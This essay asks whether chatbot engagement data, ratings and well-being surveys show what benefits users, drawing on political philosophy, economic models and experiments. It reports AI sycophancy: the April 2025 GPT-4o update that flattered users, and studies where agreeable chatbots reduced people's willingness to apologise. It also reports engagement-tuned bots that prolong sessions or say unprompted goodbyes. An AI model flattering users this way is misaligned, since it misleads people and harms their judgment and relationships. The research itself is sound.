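# Usage, regret and well-being data as evidence of what is good for AI users

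## Perfectionism, neutrality and what counts as evidence of benefit

Companies that run AI chatbots record how long people chat, whether they come back and which answers they mark as good. Some also ask users about regret, loneliness or dependence. A company might hope to learn from this data what benefits its users. Philosophers have long argued about whether anyone can know what is good for another person better than that person does, and a company's use of this data is a new case of that question.

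Suppose a company finds that some of its users talk to its chatbot for hours a day, rate the conversations highly, and say in a survey that they have few friends. The company knows that these users return and approve of what they get, but it does not yet know whether the chatbot stops them from making friends or provides company while they have few. It also does not know whether a person who is content with this arrangement is missing anything. That is a question about value, and logging more data may or may not help to settle it.

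### Perfectionism and neutrality

In philosophy, perfectionists hold that some activities, states and relationships are good in themselves, and not because people desire or enjoy them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007). The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism* (2021) gives the usual candidates as knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals. A *perfectionist judgment* is a judgment that some activity, trait or way of living is good for people whether or not they want or enjoy it. An example is "An evening with a friend is better for you than an evening with a chatbot, even if you prefer the chatbot."

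Perfectionists disagree about what makes good things good. McDevitt (2016), in *An Argument For Anti-Perfectionism*, quotes Thomas Hurka's version, which holds that certain properties make up human nature and that a good life develops them to a high degree. Other perfectionists defend a list of goods. Those who follow Hurka have to explain which properties are central to being human and why developing them is good, and those who defend a list have to explain why it includes these goods and not others. It seems that neither explanation could come from reading chat logs.

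McDevitt also separates the claim that people fare better the closer they come to an ideal life (prudential perfectionism) from the claim that the state should promote such lives (political perfectionism). Joseph Raz is the best-known defender of the political claim, which he makes in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz thinks autonomy is a necessary part of a good life but has value only when people use it to pursue worthwhile options, so a government that closes off a worthless option may do no harm. He calls some conceptions of the good "worthless and demeaning" and thinks political action may curtail them. He is also a pluralist who thinks there are many good and incompatible ways to live, so a developer who followed him would not need to have one ideal user in mind.

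The main rival view is that the state should stay neutral between conceptions of the good. One version forbids the state to promote the good without the consent of those subject to it, and another forbids it to do so without a consensus in society. The version most relevant here, *justificatory neutrality*, requires that a policy's justification not rest on a contested view of what makes a life good. Suppose a company ends every chatbot session after two hours. The rule is neutral in this sense if the company's reason is that many users asked for help in stopping, but not if its reason is that a life spent talking to a machine is a poor one. The requirement leaves room for values that nearly everyone shares, so a company could still try to relieve loneliness that its users complain of.

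John Rawls made neutrality the orthodox liberal position with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to McDevitt, by *Political Liberalism* (1993) Rawls wanted an account of justice that presupposed no view about which lives are valuable. Jonathan Quong, who revived the Rawlsian case in 2011, objects to perfectionist policies on grounds of equal status. Quong thinks a state that favours some pursuits for their greater ethical worth presumes that some citizens are not fully capable of forming and revising their own idea of a good life. Perfectionists answer that supposing people make mistakes is no insult, and that a state supposes the same whenever it enforces a disputed view of justice. The general form of this answer, which McDevitt calls the asymmetry objection, is that neutralists must explain why a state may act on its judgments about justice but not on its judgments about flourishing.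 McDevitt finds that Quong does not meet this objection, though McDevitt himself defends neutrality on other grounds.

The dispute continues among writers on AI. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that AI systems can at best approximate political neutrality, but allows that neutrality of justification may be possible for anyone who accepts that this neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance.

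### A company is not a state

Rawls, Raz and Quong were writing about governments, and some of their arguments are weaker when applied to a company. *Prophylactic Neutrality, Oppression, and the Reverse Pascal's Wager* (Clarke 2012) takes up an argument that starts from the state's near-monopoly on force. A government that may not act on ideals of the good has one fewer motive to oppress people. Clarke treats the choice as a bet, since nobody yet knows whether the true account of the good would license oppression if governments acted on it. Oppression is much worse than the loss of some worthwhile policies, so the prudent choice is neutrality. This reasoning applies less strongly to a company, which cannot imprison anyone and whose users can often go to a competitor if they dislike the product's manner. Rawls, as Clarke reads him, also required neutrality only for constitutional essentials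 and matters of basic justice, and a chatbot's tone is not close to either.

Chatbot companies resemble states more closely when states act without force. Governments subsidise what they think is valuable and make what they think is worthless more expensive. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that deliberately altering people's options is both manipulative and insulting. A chatbot company alters options constantly when it decides whether the chatbot suggests a break, whether it asks about the user's friends, and how warmly it greets someone who has come back for the fifth time that day. George Sher, a perfectionist, argues against Waldron that every government shapes its citizens' preferences whatever it does, so doing it on purpose does not in itself reduce their autonomy any further. His argument seems to apply to companies too, since none can release a chatbot without defaults.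 But it concerns autonomy, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, an argument of this kind does not answer the objection that altering people's options insults them.

The company is worse placed than a government in two respects. Its users did not elect it, and agreeing to its terms of service is hardly consent to a programme of moral improvement. It may also make money from the hours whose value is in doubt. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, leaves open who has the standing to define flourishing, naming individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates, and when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term good. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) advises developers to build on research into human well-being and, in the same recommendations,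 to prioritise public justification and legitimacy. A developer who follows both recommendations needs evidence about well-being and a reason for acting on it that people with different ideas of a good life could accept.

### Three theories of well-being

Whether the users in the example benefit depends on what benefit consists in. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorts the answers into three kinds, and most later writers have kept these categories.

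Hedonists hold that what is best for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. They would ask whether the hours with the chatbot are more pleasant overall than the hours the user would otherwise have had.

Desire theorists hold that what is best for someone is what would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. Many count only the desires a person has, or would have, when they know the relevant facts, so they would ask whether these users would want this life if they understood the others open to them.

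Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not people want them. Parfit gives knowledge, rational activity and the development of one's abilities as examples of good things, and being deceived or manipulated as examples of bad ones. If friendship belongs on the list, a user without friends lacks something good even if they are content.

Perfectionist judgments about benefit belong with objective list theories. Hurka's kind of perfectionism offers one explanation of why things are on the list, which is that they perfect human nature. Accepting such judgments doesn't commit anyone to interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that a person could hold a highly elitist view of what makes lives go well and still forbid all paternalism. Similarly, a developer could judge that its heaviest users live badly and conclude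 that it has no right to interfere.

### The objection from knowledge

Someone who accepts that some lives are better than others may still doubt that an authority can tell which. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this doubt in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that each person has far more at stake in their own well-being than anyone else has, and that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances incomparably better than others can. An authority that overrules them must rely on general presumptions, which may be false and which outsiders are likely to misapply even when they are true. Mill adds that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it mostly follows its own tastes. He cites the Puritans, who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had the power.

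Mill thought that people can tell better from worse and owe each other help in doing so. Elsewhere he proposed that those who have tried two pleasures can say which is higher. He allowed advice, even unsolicited advice, but ruled out compelling an adult of ordinary understanding for their own good when no one else's interests are at stake. A chatbot that points out that a conversation is in its fourth hour is well within these limits. A chatbot that locks the user out is a harder case. It overrules the user's choice, but Mill also thought that we may avoid the company of people whose conduct we disapprove of, and withdrawing a service is not quite the same as legal compulsion.

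According to McDevitt, Brian Barry thinks there is reason to doubt that anyone can know a conception of the good to be true, and concludes that the state should appeal to none. McDevitt replies that the same doubt would also undermine judgments about justice, which Barry wants to keep. Mill claims that the authority knows less than the individual, and better user data could in principle reverse that. But no amount of data can resolve Barry's doubt until someone explains how observing people could provide evidence of what is good for them.

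### The developer's reply

The reply to Mill is that a developer has evidence that Mill's authorities lacked. They saw a few people from outside, whereas a developer observes millions, often over months, and many of those people type into the product the feelings and circumstances that Mill thought only they could know. The developer can also experiment. It can randomly assign users to a warmer or cooler chatbot and compare the groups some weeks later, and researchers at OpenAI and MIT have run a trial of roughly this kind. A user cannot compare their life with the one they would have led without the chatbot.

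If this reply works, it answers only Mill's point about knowledge. It doesn't answer his point about motive, because a company cares less about a stranger's well-being than the stranger does. It also doesn't answer Quong's objection, which doesn't depend on the authority being ignorant.

Developers use two older methods of measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being recounts that economists began inferring people's preferences from their choices, partly because pleasure and pain are hard to measure, while psychologists who study happiness ask people how content they are.

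| Kind of data | Where it comes from | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Product logs | How much and how often a person uses the product: session length, messages, return visits |
| Rating | The user, on the spot | An immediate verdict on a response or conversation, such as a thumbs up or down |
| Regret report | The user, afterwards | A statement that they wish they had acted or spent their time differently |
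| Affective use | The content of conversations, or users' own accounts | Use of the chatbot for emotional purposes: support, companionship, regulating mood |
| Well-being scale | A questionnaire | Answers averaged into a score for a state such as loneliness or emotional dependence |

Concluding from any row of this table that a developer has unusual knowledge of what is good for its users takes four steps: measurement, causation, value and position. Each step can fail independently of the others.

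The measurement step is the claim that the number tracks some state of the user. A user with four hours of logged use might have been absorbed in conversation, or might have left a window open on a second screen. A thumbs up might express pleasure, relief at a correct answer, or habit. In the example, the survey answer about friends depends on whom the respondent counts as a friend, so two people with the same social life could answer differently.

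The assistant must also have caused the state. People may seek out chatbots because they already have few friends, in which case the logs show only where lonely people go. Random assignment deals with this problem for groups, since chance rather than the user's situation decides who gets which version. But an average effect of zero is compatible with a product that helps half its users and harms the other half, and a developer who applies the average to one person is again relying on Mill's general presumptions.

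The value step needs a *value premise*, a claim that the measured state is good or bad. A developer who measures only pleasure or preference satisfaction still needs one, because they have to assume that pleasure or the fulfilment of desire is what makes a life go well, and no count of messages could establish that. Parfit does call the versions of hedonism and desire theory he favours purely descriptive, because they appeal only to what a person prefers, or would prefer given full knowledge of the non-evaluative facts, whereas the objective-list theory appeals directly to facts about value. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, every theory of well-being ultimately rests on reflective judgment, even when it draws on empirical evidence.

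Some value premises are much easier to grant than others. Hedonists, desire theorists and most objective-list theorists will agree that something is wrong if a user is lonely and hates it, so a company can act on that judgment without choosing between their theories. But it is a perfectionist judgment to say that a user who is happy having few friends is missing something, and that claim needs much stronger evidence.

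The position step is the claim that the developer knows all this better than others do. Mill compared the authority with the individual, but a developer that claims unusual knowledge should also be compared with the user's friends, with psychologists who have studied loneliness for decades without access to anyone's chat logs, and with regulators and outside researchers who could learn as much if the company shared its data. The result may differ at each step. A developer could know more than anyone about how its chatbot changes the way people spend their evenings, and still have no better grounds than a user's sister for calling the change bad.

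## Time spent and return visits

Engagement data is the most plentiful of the five kinds because a company's servers log every message automatically. To use it as evidence of benefit, the company must assume that people spend their time on what is good for them. Economists have long made a weaker version of this assumption, called revealed preference.

### Revealed preference

If a shopper could afford either of two jackets and buys the blue one, an economist infers that the shopper prefers the blue one. This inference doesn't rely on survey answers, and a purchase is harder to fake than an opinion because the shopper has to pay for it. By the same reasoning, someone who spends an hour with a chatbot values that hour at least as much as the next best thing they could have done with it.

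The inference holds only if the person knows roughly what they are choosing. A user who believes a chatbot's false medical advice does not. The person also needs real alternatives, so an employee reveals little by using a tool that a manager requires. Finally, the choice has to reflect what the person wants on the whole, rather than an impulse they would prefer not to have. Even then, it shows only a preference, and the company still needs a value premise. Most criticism of engagement data concerns impulse, probably because researchers can test for it.

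### A model of sessions that run too long

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would be a safer choice. The paper models an online platform that wants only to make its users happy. Any failure in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, and a company could not fix it just by caring less about profit.

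In the model a user consumes one item after another. With probability *p* an item appeals to impulse, and the user goes on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the user reflects, and leaves if they have had enough. After each item there is a probability *q* that they still want more. While they do, an item is worth *v* on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. Every item costs *W*, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. The authors call *p* the content's "moreishness". The expected results are:

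value of a session = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

length of a session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the items they consumed because they could not stop. Both terms add to the length, which is all the company observes, but the second subtracts from the value.

Suppose a chatbot session has five useful turns, each of which provides 1 unit of benefit and takes time worth 0.4 units. The session is worth 5 × (1 − 0.4) = 3. Now add ten worthless turns that the user cannot resist. They provide no benefit and take time worth 10 × 0.4 = 4, so the session's value falls to −1. (In the model's terms, *q* is 0.8 and *p* has risen from 0 to about 0.91.) The session is now three times as long, so a company that measured benefit by session length would record a large increase.

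Users in the model foresee their own weakness, so they would not start a session they expected to be worth −1. In the example, a session breaks even at seven and a half worthless turns, so if a company made its chatbot steadily harder to leave, average sessions would grow from 5 turns to 12.5, and then the user would quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the version with the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero value. They think this may help explain why someone who announces that they are deleting their account is often among the heaviest users.

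Sessions can also become longer and worse for users who aren't acting on impulse. If the chatbot spreads the same five units of help over ten turns, the user's net benefit is 5 − 4 = 1 instead of 3. A chatbot that gives half an answer and offers the other half on request would have this effect.

Long sessions are not always a bad sign. Some changes make a product both harder to put down and more valuable, in which case value rises with session length up to a point, then falls. If nothing the product offers is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable, a company that maximises engagement comes close to maximising value. But the company cannot tell from session lengths alone which situation it is in.

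The model also rests on an openly stated value premise, that a person's reflective preferences are the real ones. That seems right for the chips, but less obviously right for someone who planned to spend ten minutes with a chatbot and stayed an hour because the conversation became interesting, since the plan may have been the mistake.

### Return visits

In the model, users decide whether to start a visit by reflecting on what it will probably be worth, and impulse affects only whether they continue. The decision to come back therefore contains information that session length does not, and Kleinberg and colleagues advise platforms to look at how many people use the product and how often.

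This works best across many users, because they value their time differently. If seven worthless turns are added to the five useful ones, the visit is still worth 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 to a user who values their time at 0.4 a turn, so they keep coming, but a user who values it at 0.5 stays away because the visit is worth 2.5 − 3.5 = −1. A company that tested the new version on a random half of its users would see the pattern expected from junk food, with fewer people coming and longer sessions among those who did.

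A return visit is still weak evidence about any one person. It shows that they expected the visit to beat the alternative, but not by how much, so a user who gets 3 units and a user who gets 0.2 look the same. It also depends on how good the alternative is. If a user's friends drift away, an evening without the chatbot is worth less than it was, and the user will return more often although the chatbot has not improved. If the chatbot is part of the reason the friends drifted away, the return rate goes up because of a harm. (Whether heavy use does lead to dependence is a matter for the studies of emotional use.)

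Return visits can also come from habit. Someone who opens a chatbot at every idle moment may not be deciding to use it, in which case the visit is weak evidence that the chatbot is good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation out of their model and suggest adding it in later work.

### What OpenAI counts

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a short public statement dated 4 August 2025, OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what [they] came for". OpenAI also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it thinks this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked.

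The model supports giving less weight to time spent. But asking whether users did what they came for misses the problem with the fifteen-turn session in the example. That user got all the help they wanted in the first five turns, so the visit counts as a success even though it left them worse off. OpenAI also does not explain how it finds out what a user came for. The purpose is clear when someone pastes in their lab results, but a user passing a dull evening may not have one.

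The argument from return visits again relies on revealed preference, and it is stronger when visits are further apart. A person who comes back after a month with a question about a lease has probably chosen to, but a person who opens the app a dozen times a day may hardly notice doing it. Successful help can also remove the reason to return. OpenAI argues that its interests match its users' because people whom ChatGPT really helps will keep subscribing. Paying for a subscription is more deliberate than opening an app, though some people forget to cancel.

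In the same statement, OpenAI introduced reminders that suggest a break during long sessions. Kleinberg and his co-authors had already reasoned that users who still want to continue will ignore such a reminder, while some of those who stayed on impulse will leave. If many people leave right after it appears, the product was hard to stop using. A company that showed reminders in a random half of its long sessions would have much better evidence about impulse than total minutes could provide.

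OpenAI's later push to raise daily use makes its return figures harder to interpret. According to Gizmodo, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives declared a "code orange" over competition in October 2025 and set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Daily use is decent evidence of usefulness as long as nobody is trying to raise it. Once it is a target, staff can meet it by sending notifications or making the model more ingratiating, as well as by improving its answers. OpenAI already knew the danger of an ingratiating model from the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which had made the model too agreeable.

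In January 2026, shortly before it began testing ads, OpenAI published a set of principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). They include the statement "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and a promise to put user trust and experience before revenue, but no similar limit on optimising for return visits. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) wrote that month that the pledge on time spent would be harder to keep than OpenAI's other promises about ads. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualised ad revenue of $1 billion and more than a billion weekly users. By October, the ads ran in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

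How much advertising tempts OpenAI to lengthen sessions depends on what advertisers pay for. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* describes a move towards charging for clicks. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI now says most campaigns pay for clicks or aim at outcomes such as purchases. A company paid this way gains little when people simply chat for longer, and more when they keep coming back with something to buy. OpenAI therefore probably gives up less revenue through its pledge about time than it seems to, and the commercial pressure falls on return visits, which it still treats as a sign of usefulness.

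Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* (2026) cites estimates by the analytics firm Apptopia that the average daily user's time in ChatGPT fell from 25.2 minutes a day in early March 2026 to 20.6 in mid-May. It reports no direct link between the fall and the ads. OpenAI may have kept its word and made the product quicker to use, but people may also have liked it less or taken their longer tasks elsewhere.

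### Two tests from social media

The model shows that engagement and benefit can diverge, but the best evidence of how far they do in practice comes from social media. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then randomly assigned two treatments, independently of each other.

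The first was a bonus of $2.50 for every hour by which participants cut their use. Over the three weeks it was offered, they cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. So people's use of these apps today depends partly on their use last month, which is the pattern that makes return visits unreliable as evidence. Participants predicted this effect accurately when asked. People planning around their own habits would have cut back before the bonus began, but participants who knew it was coming hardly did. Users in the Kleinberg model look ahead more carefully than these participants did.

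The second treatment let people set daily limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not override one on the spot. Setting limits was optional, but 78% of people set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were on average willing to pay for the tool, which is hard to explain unless they expected to use the apps more than they wanted. In an economic model that allows for habit making the problem worse, lack of self-control accounts for an estimated 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The 22-minute reduction is an experimental result, while the 48-minute estimate also depends on the model's assumptions. Both figures come from people who chose to take part and had help setting their limits.

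The 31% is an average over very different users. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that unwanted use was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. They add that habit need not make people worse off, since it can reflect learning or investment, and that it is harmful when combined with weak self-control. Overuse also does not make the product bad on balance. They value the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of a single platform's value to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The bonus raised an index of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness or life satisfaction.

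The second test compared what people engage with to what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and Twitter's own experiments had found that it made people spend more time on the site. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see others like it.

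Overall, users in the study slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were much angrier, and its selection as a whole contained more hostility towards political opponents. On this evidence, engagement was a tolerable guide to what users wanted on average but a poor guide to what they wanted from the content that most provoked them, and a company that looked only at the average would have missed this difference. The study covers a single moment, and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall.

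Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's tweets by stated preference. The new ranking was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Even though users said they preferred these tweets, someone who thinks it is good for people to hear from those they disagree with would not count the change as a clear improvement.

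### From feeds to chatbots

Session length is as ambiguous for chatbots as it is for feeds, because the ambiguity follows from arithmetic. The 31% figure, however, can't be carried over to chatbots, because it describes six apps on Android phones in 2020, before short videos had spread across the platforms. A chatbot also differs from a feed in ways that could raise or lower the figure.

A feed supplies the next item automatically, while a chatbot waits for the user to type. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to products that wait for the user, where having to choose the next item interrupts impulse and gives the user a chance to reflect. They add that previews of what comes next can trigger the impulse again. A chatbot that ends every reply with a tempting offer to continue works much like a row of video thumbnails. A chatbot also writes its replies for one user, whereas Twitter's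 algorithm could only choose among tweets that other people had written.

People often tell a chatbot what they want, too, so its developer can judge a session by whether they got it. That advantage may be shrinking. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests and advice overtook writing. Many requests outside work still have a definite goal, such as planning a birthday party, but it is harder to tell when a conversation about whether to leave one's husband has achieved its purpose.

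Research on self-control in chatbot use is at an early stage. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) uses online forum posts to distinguish people who are absorbed in escapist role-play, people who are attached to a chatbot as a companion, and people who cannot stop asking one question after another. The three types may need different remedies, but they would look alike in a log of session lengths. People who post about their addiction already believe they have a problem, so the study can describe what losing control of chatbot use is like but not how common it is.

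A chatbot company could repeat the limit experiment to measure how much users themselves want to cut their use. It would offer a random group of users a daily limit that they set one day and cannot lift the next, then record how many set one and how far their use falls. Users who talk to a chatbot for hours, have few friends and are content with both would set no limit, so the experiment would count all of their hours as wanted.

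## Ratings and satisfaction

Companies can ask users what they thought of a session, or let them rate individual replies, as ChatGPT does with its thumbs up button. Unlike continued use, these ratings express an opinion. Companies also train their models on them, so misreading the ratings changes how the chatbot behaves for everyone.

### How a thumbs up changes a model

Developers first trained chatbots on the opinions of paid annotators, using a method they call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. The developer then trains a *preference model*, which gives every reply a score, to predict these choices. In the version that Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's chatbot characters, the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is

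1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Once the predictions fit the annotators' choices, the preference model can score replies that no person has read, and the developer uses the scores as a reward. The chatbot writes replies to a large set of prompts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

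A thumbs up applies to a single reply, so the method needs a small change. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe doing this at Meta with the heart emoji that users can attach to its assistant's replies. Only about one reply in a thousand got a heart, so they assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a model to predict from the conversation whether a reply would get one. They then added this prediction to the chatbot's reward, alongside helpfulness and safety scores based on annotators' judgments.

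Researchers tested three versions of a chatbot on live users, each trained with a different weight on getting heart reactions. The version with the heaviest weight got 28% more hearts than the one with no weight on them, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It was more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also often said goodbye, in some conversations turn after turn, to users who had shown no sign of leaving. Users often leave a heart when a friendly conversation ends, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one.

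The users who give these hearts are an unusual sample. They tend to give hearts in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. In the training data, replies that got no reaction count as failures to earn a heart, although many users probably never react to anything.

Users also rate responses too early to know much about whether they helped. Someone who asks how to confront a colleague, for example, rates the advice before speaking to the colleague. At that point they can judge whether the reply is clear, polite and what they hoped to hear, but usually not whether it is right, because if they could judge that, they would have had less reason to ask.

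Paid annotators at least judge every reply the company gives them. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators because they found users' reactions noisy even after extensive filtering. But they asked the annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were, so the rankings could not serve as an independent check on the company's goal of engagement. Training too hard on a preference model can even reduce engagement. For the twelfth version of Meta's characters, one preference model predicted that people would prefer the new replies more than 70% of the time, but engagement fell when Meta tested them on real users. Meta now tries to keep the predicted preference rate below 65%.

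### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of user ratings is an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

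It is unclear how new this use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's account, the software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first time OpenAI had done it. But an earlier OpenAI statement, reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's community forum, describes the ratings as part of how the company teaches its models.

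Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The automated tests looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups, also seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who had talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released it.

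OpenAI released the new model over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI now says launching the model was "the wrong call".

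Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four employees told them that users in an A/B test preferred the replies of a new version of ChatGPT and were more likely to return to it daily. Both the ratings and the return visits therefore misled OpenAI. Returning may be a more considered choice than continuing a session, but a user can reflect carefully and still return to a flattering chatbot if the flattery has convinced them that its advice was good.

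OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the investigation's reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, though some staff seem to have known quite precisely what was wrong.

### What the testers had to go on

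The testers' judgment was better than the user data, and Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the A/B tests over it. This is probably partly because the testers saw more. A user in the A/B test saw replies to their own messages, and any one compliment might have been deserved. A tester who tries twenty ideas, some of them bad, will notice that the model praises them all. It also helped that the testers had no personal stake in whether the ideas were brilliant.

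Within days, some users also got this wider view by comparing ChatGPT's replies in public. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The A/B test had measured how people reacted to praise for their own ideas before they had seen how freely the model gave it out.

OpenAI says the testers had also absorbed its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. This standard assumes, roughly, that an honest reply is better than a pleasing one. A tester could accept that premise for the modest reason that users would be annoyed once they noticed the flattery, or on the perfectionist view that living on flattery is bad for people even if they never notice. Either tester would have objected to this model, and many users did notice, so the episode is not evidence that one reason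 is better than the other.

It is also only one case, and it became public because the launch went wrong. When testers feel uneasy about a model but users keep liking it, nobody writes a post-mortem. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches based on such judgments even when A/B tests look good. That seems sensible for sycophancy, which the company had already said in writing it wanted to avoid, but it is harder to defend when staff have only their taste to go on. When GPT-5, a less flattering model, replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, some users complained that it was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend.

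### Flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied ordinary flattery, which may be harder to spot than the crude reply about the cereal cafe. They first found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

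In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the person who asked to be in the wrong. Some participants read a reply that took that person's side, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, in a preprint with the same title). The agreeable version approved of people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

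After discussing their own conflict with the agreeable chatbot, people rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were two to three times as large in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 50% of those who had read the agreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

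Participants rated the agreeable chatbot's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than the critical one's. They also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions. They described it as objective, fair or honest about as often as other participants described the critical one that way. People who were told a reply came from an AI rated it lower than people who were told it came from a person, but it influenced both groups equally. People's opinion of advice is therefore a poor guide to how the advice affects them.

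The experiments did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot, which could have pushed people to apologise more and annoyed them into giving lower ratings. The main measures also record what people intended to do after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether they did it.

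Calling the effect harmful also assumes that these people should have been more willing to make amends. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict supports that assumption. In the third experiment, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. The assumption is still plausible for many of them, since most people who fall out with a friend would like to keep the friend. An apology also matters to the person who receives it, who never sees the chatbot and so cannot rate it.

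If raters reward agreement, training on their ratings will produce more of it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier studies in which some kinds of sycophancy increased after training on human preferences. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), collecting more ratings would not solve the problem, because raters partly mistake agreement for quality. A larger sample averages out random errors but not errors in the same direction.

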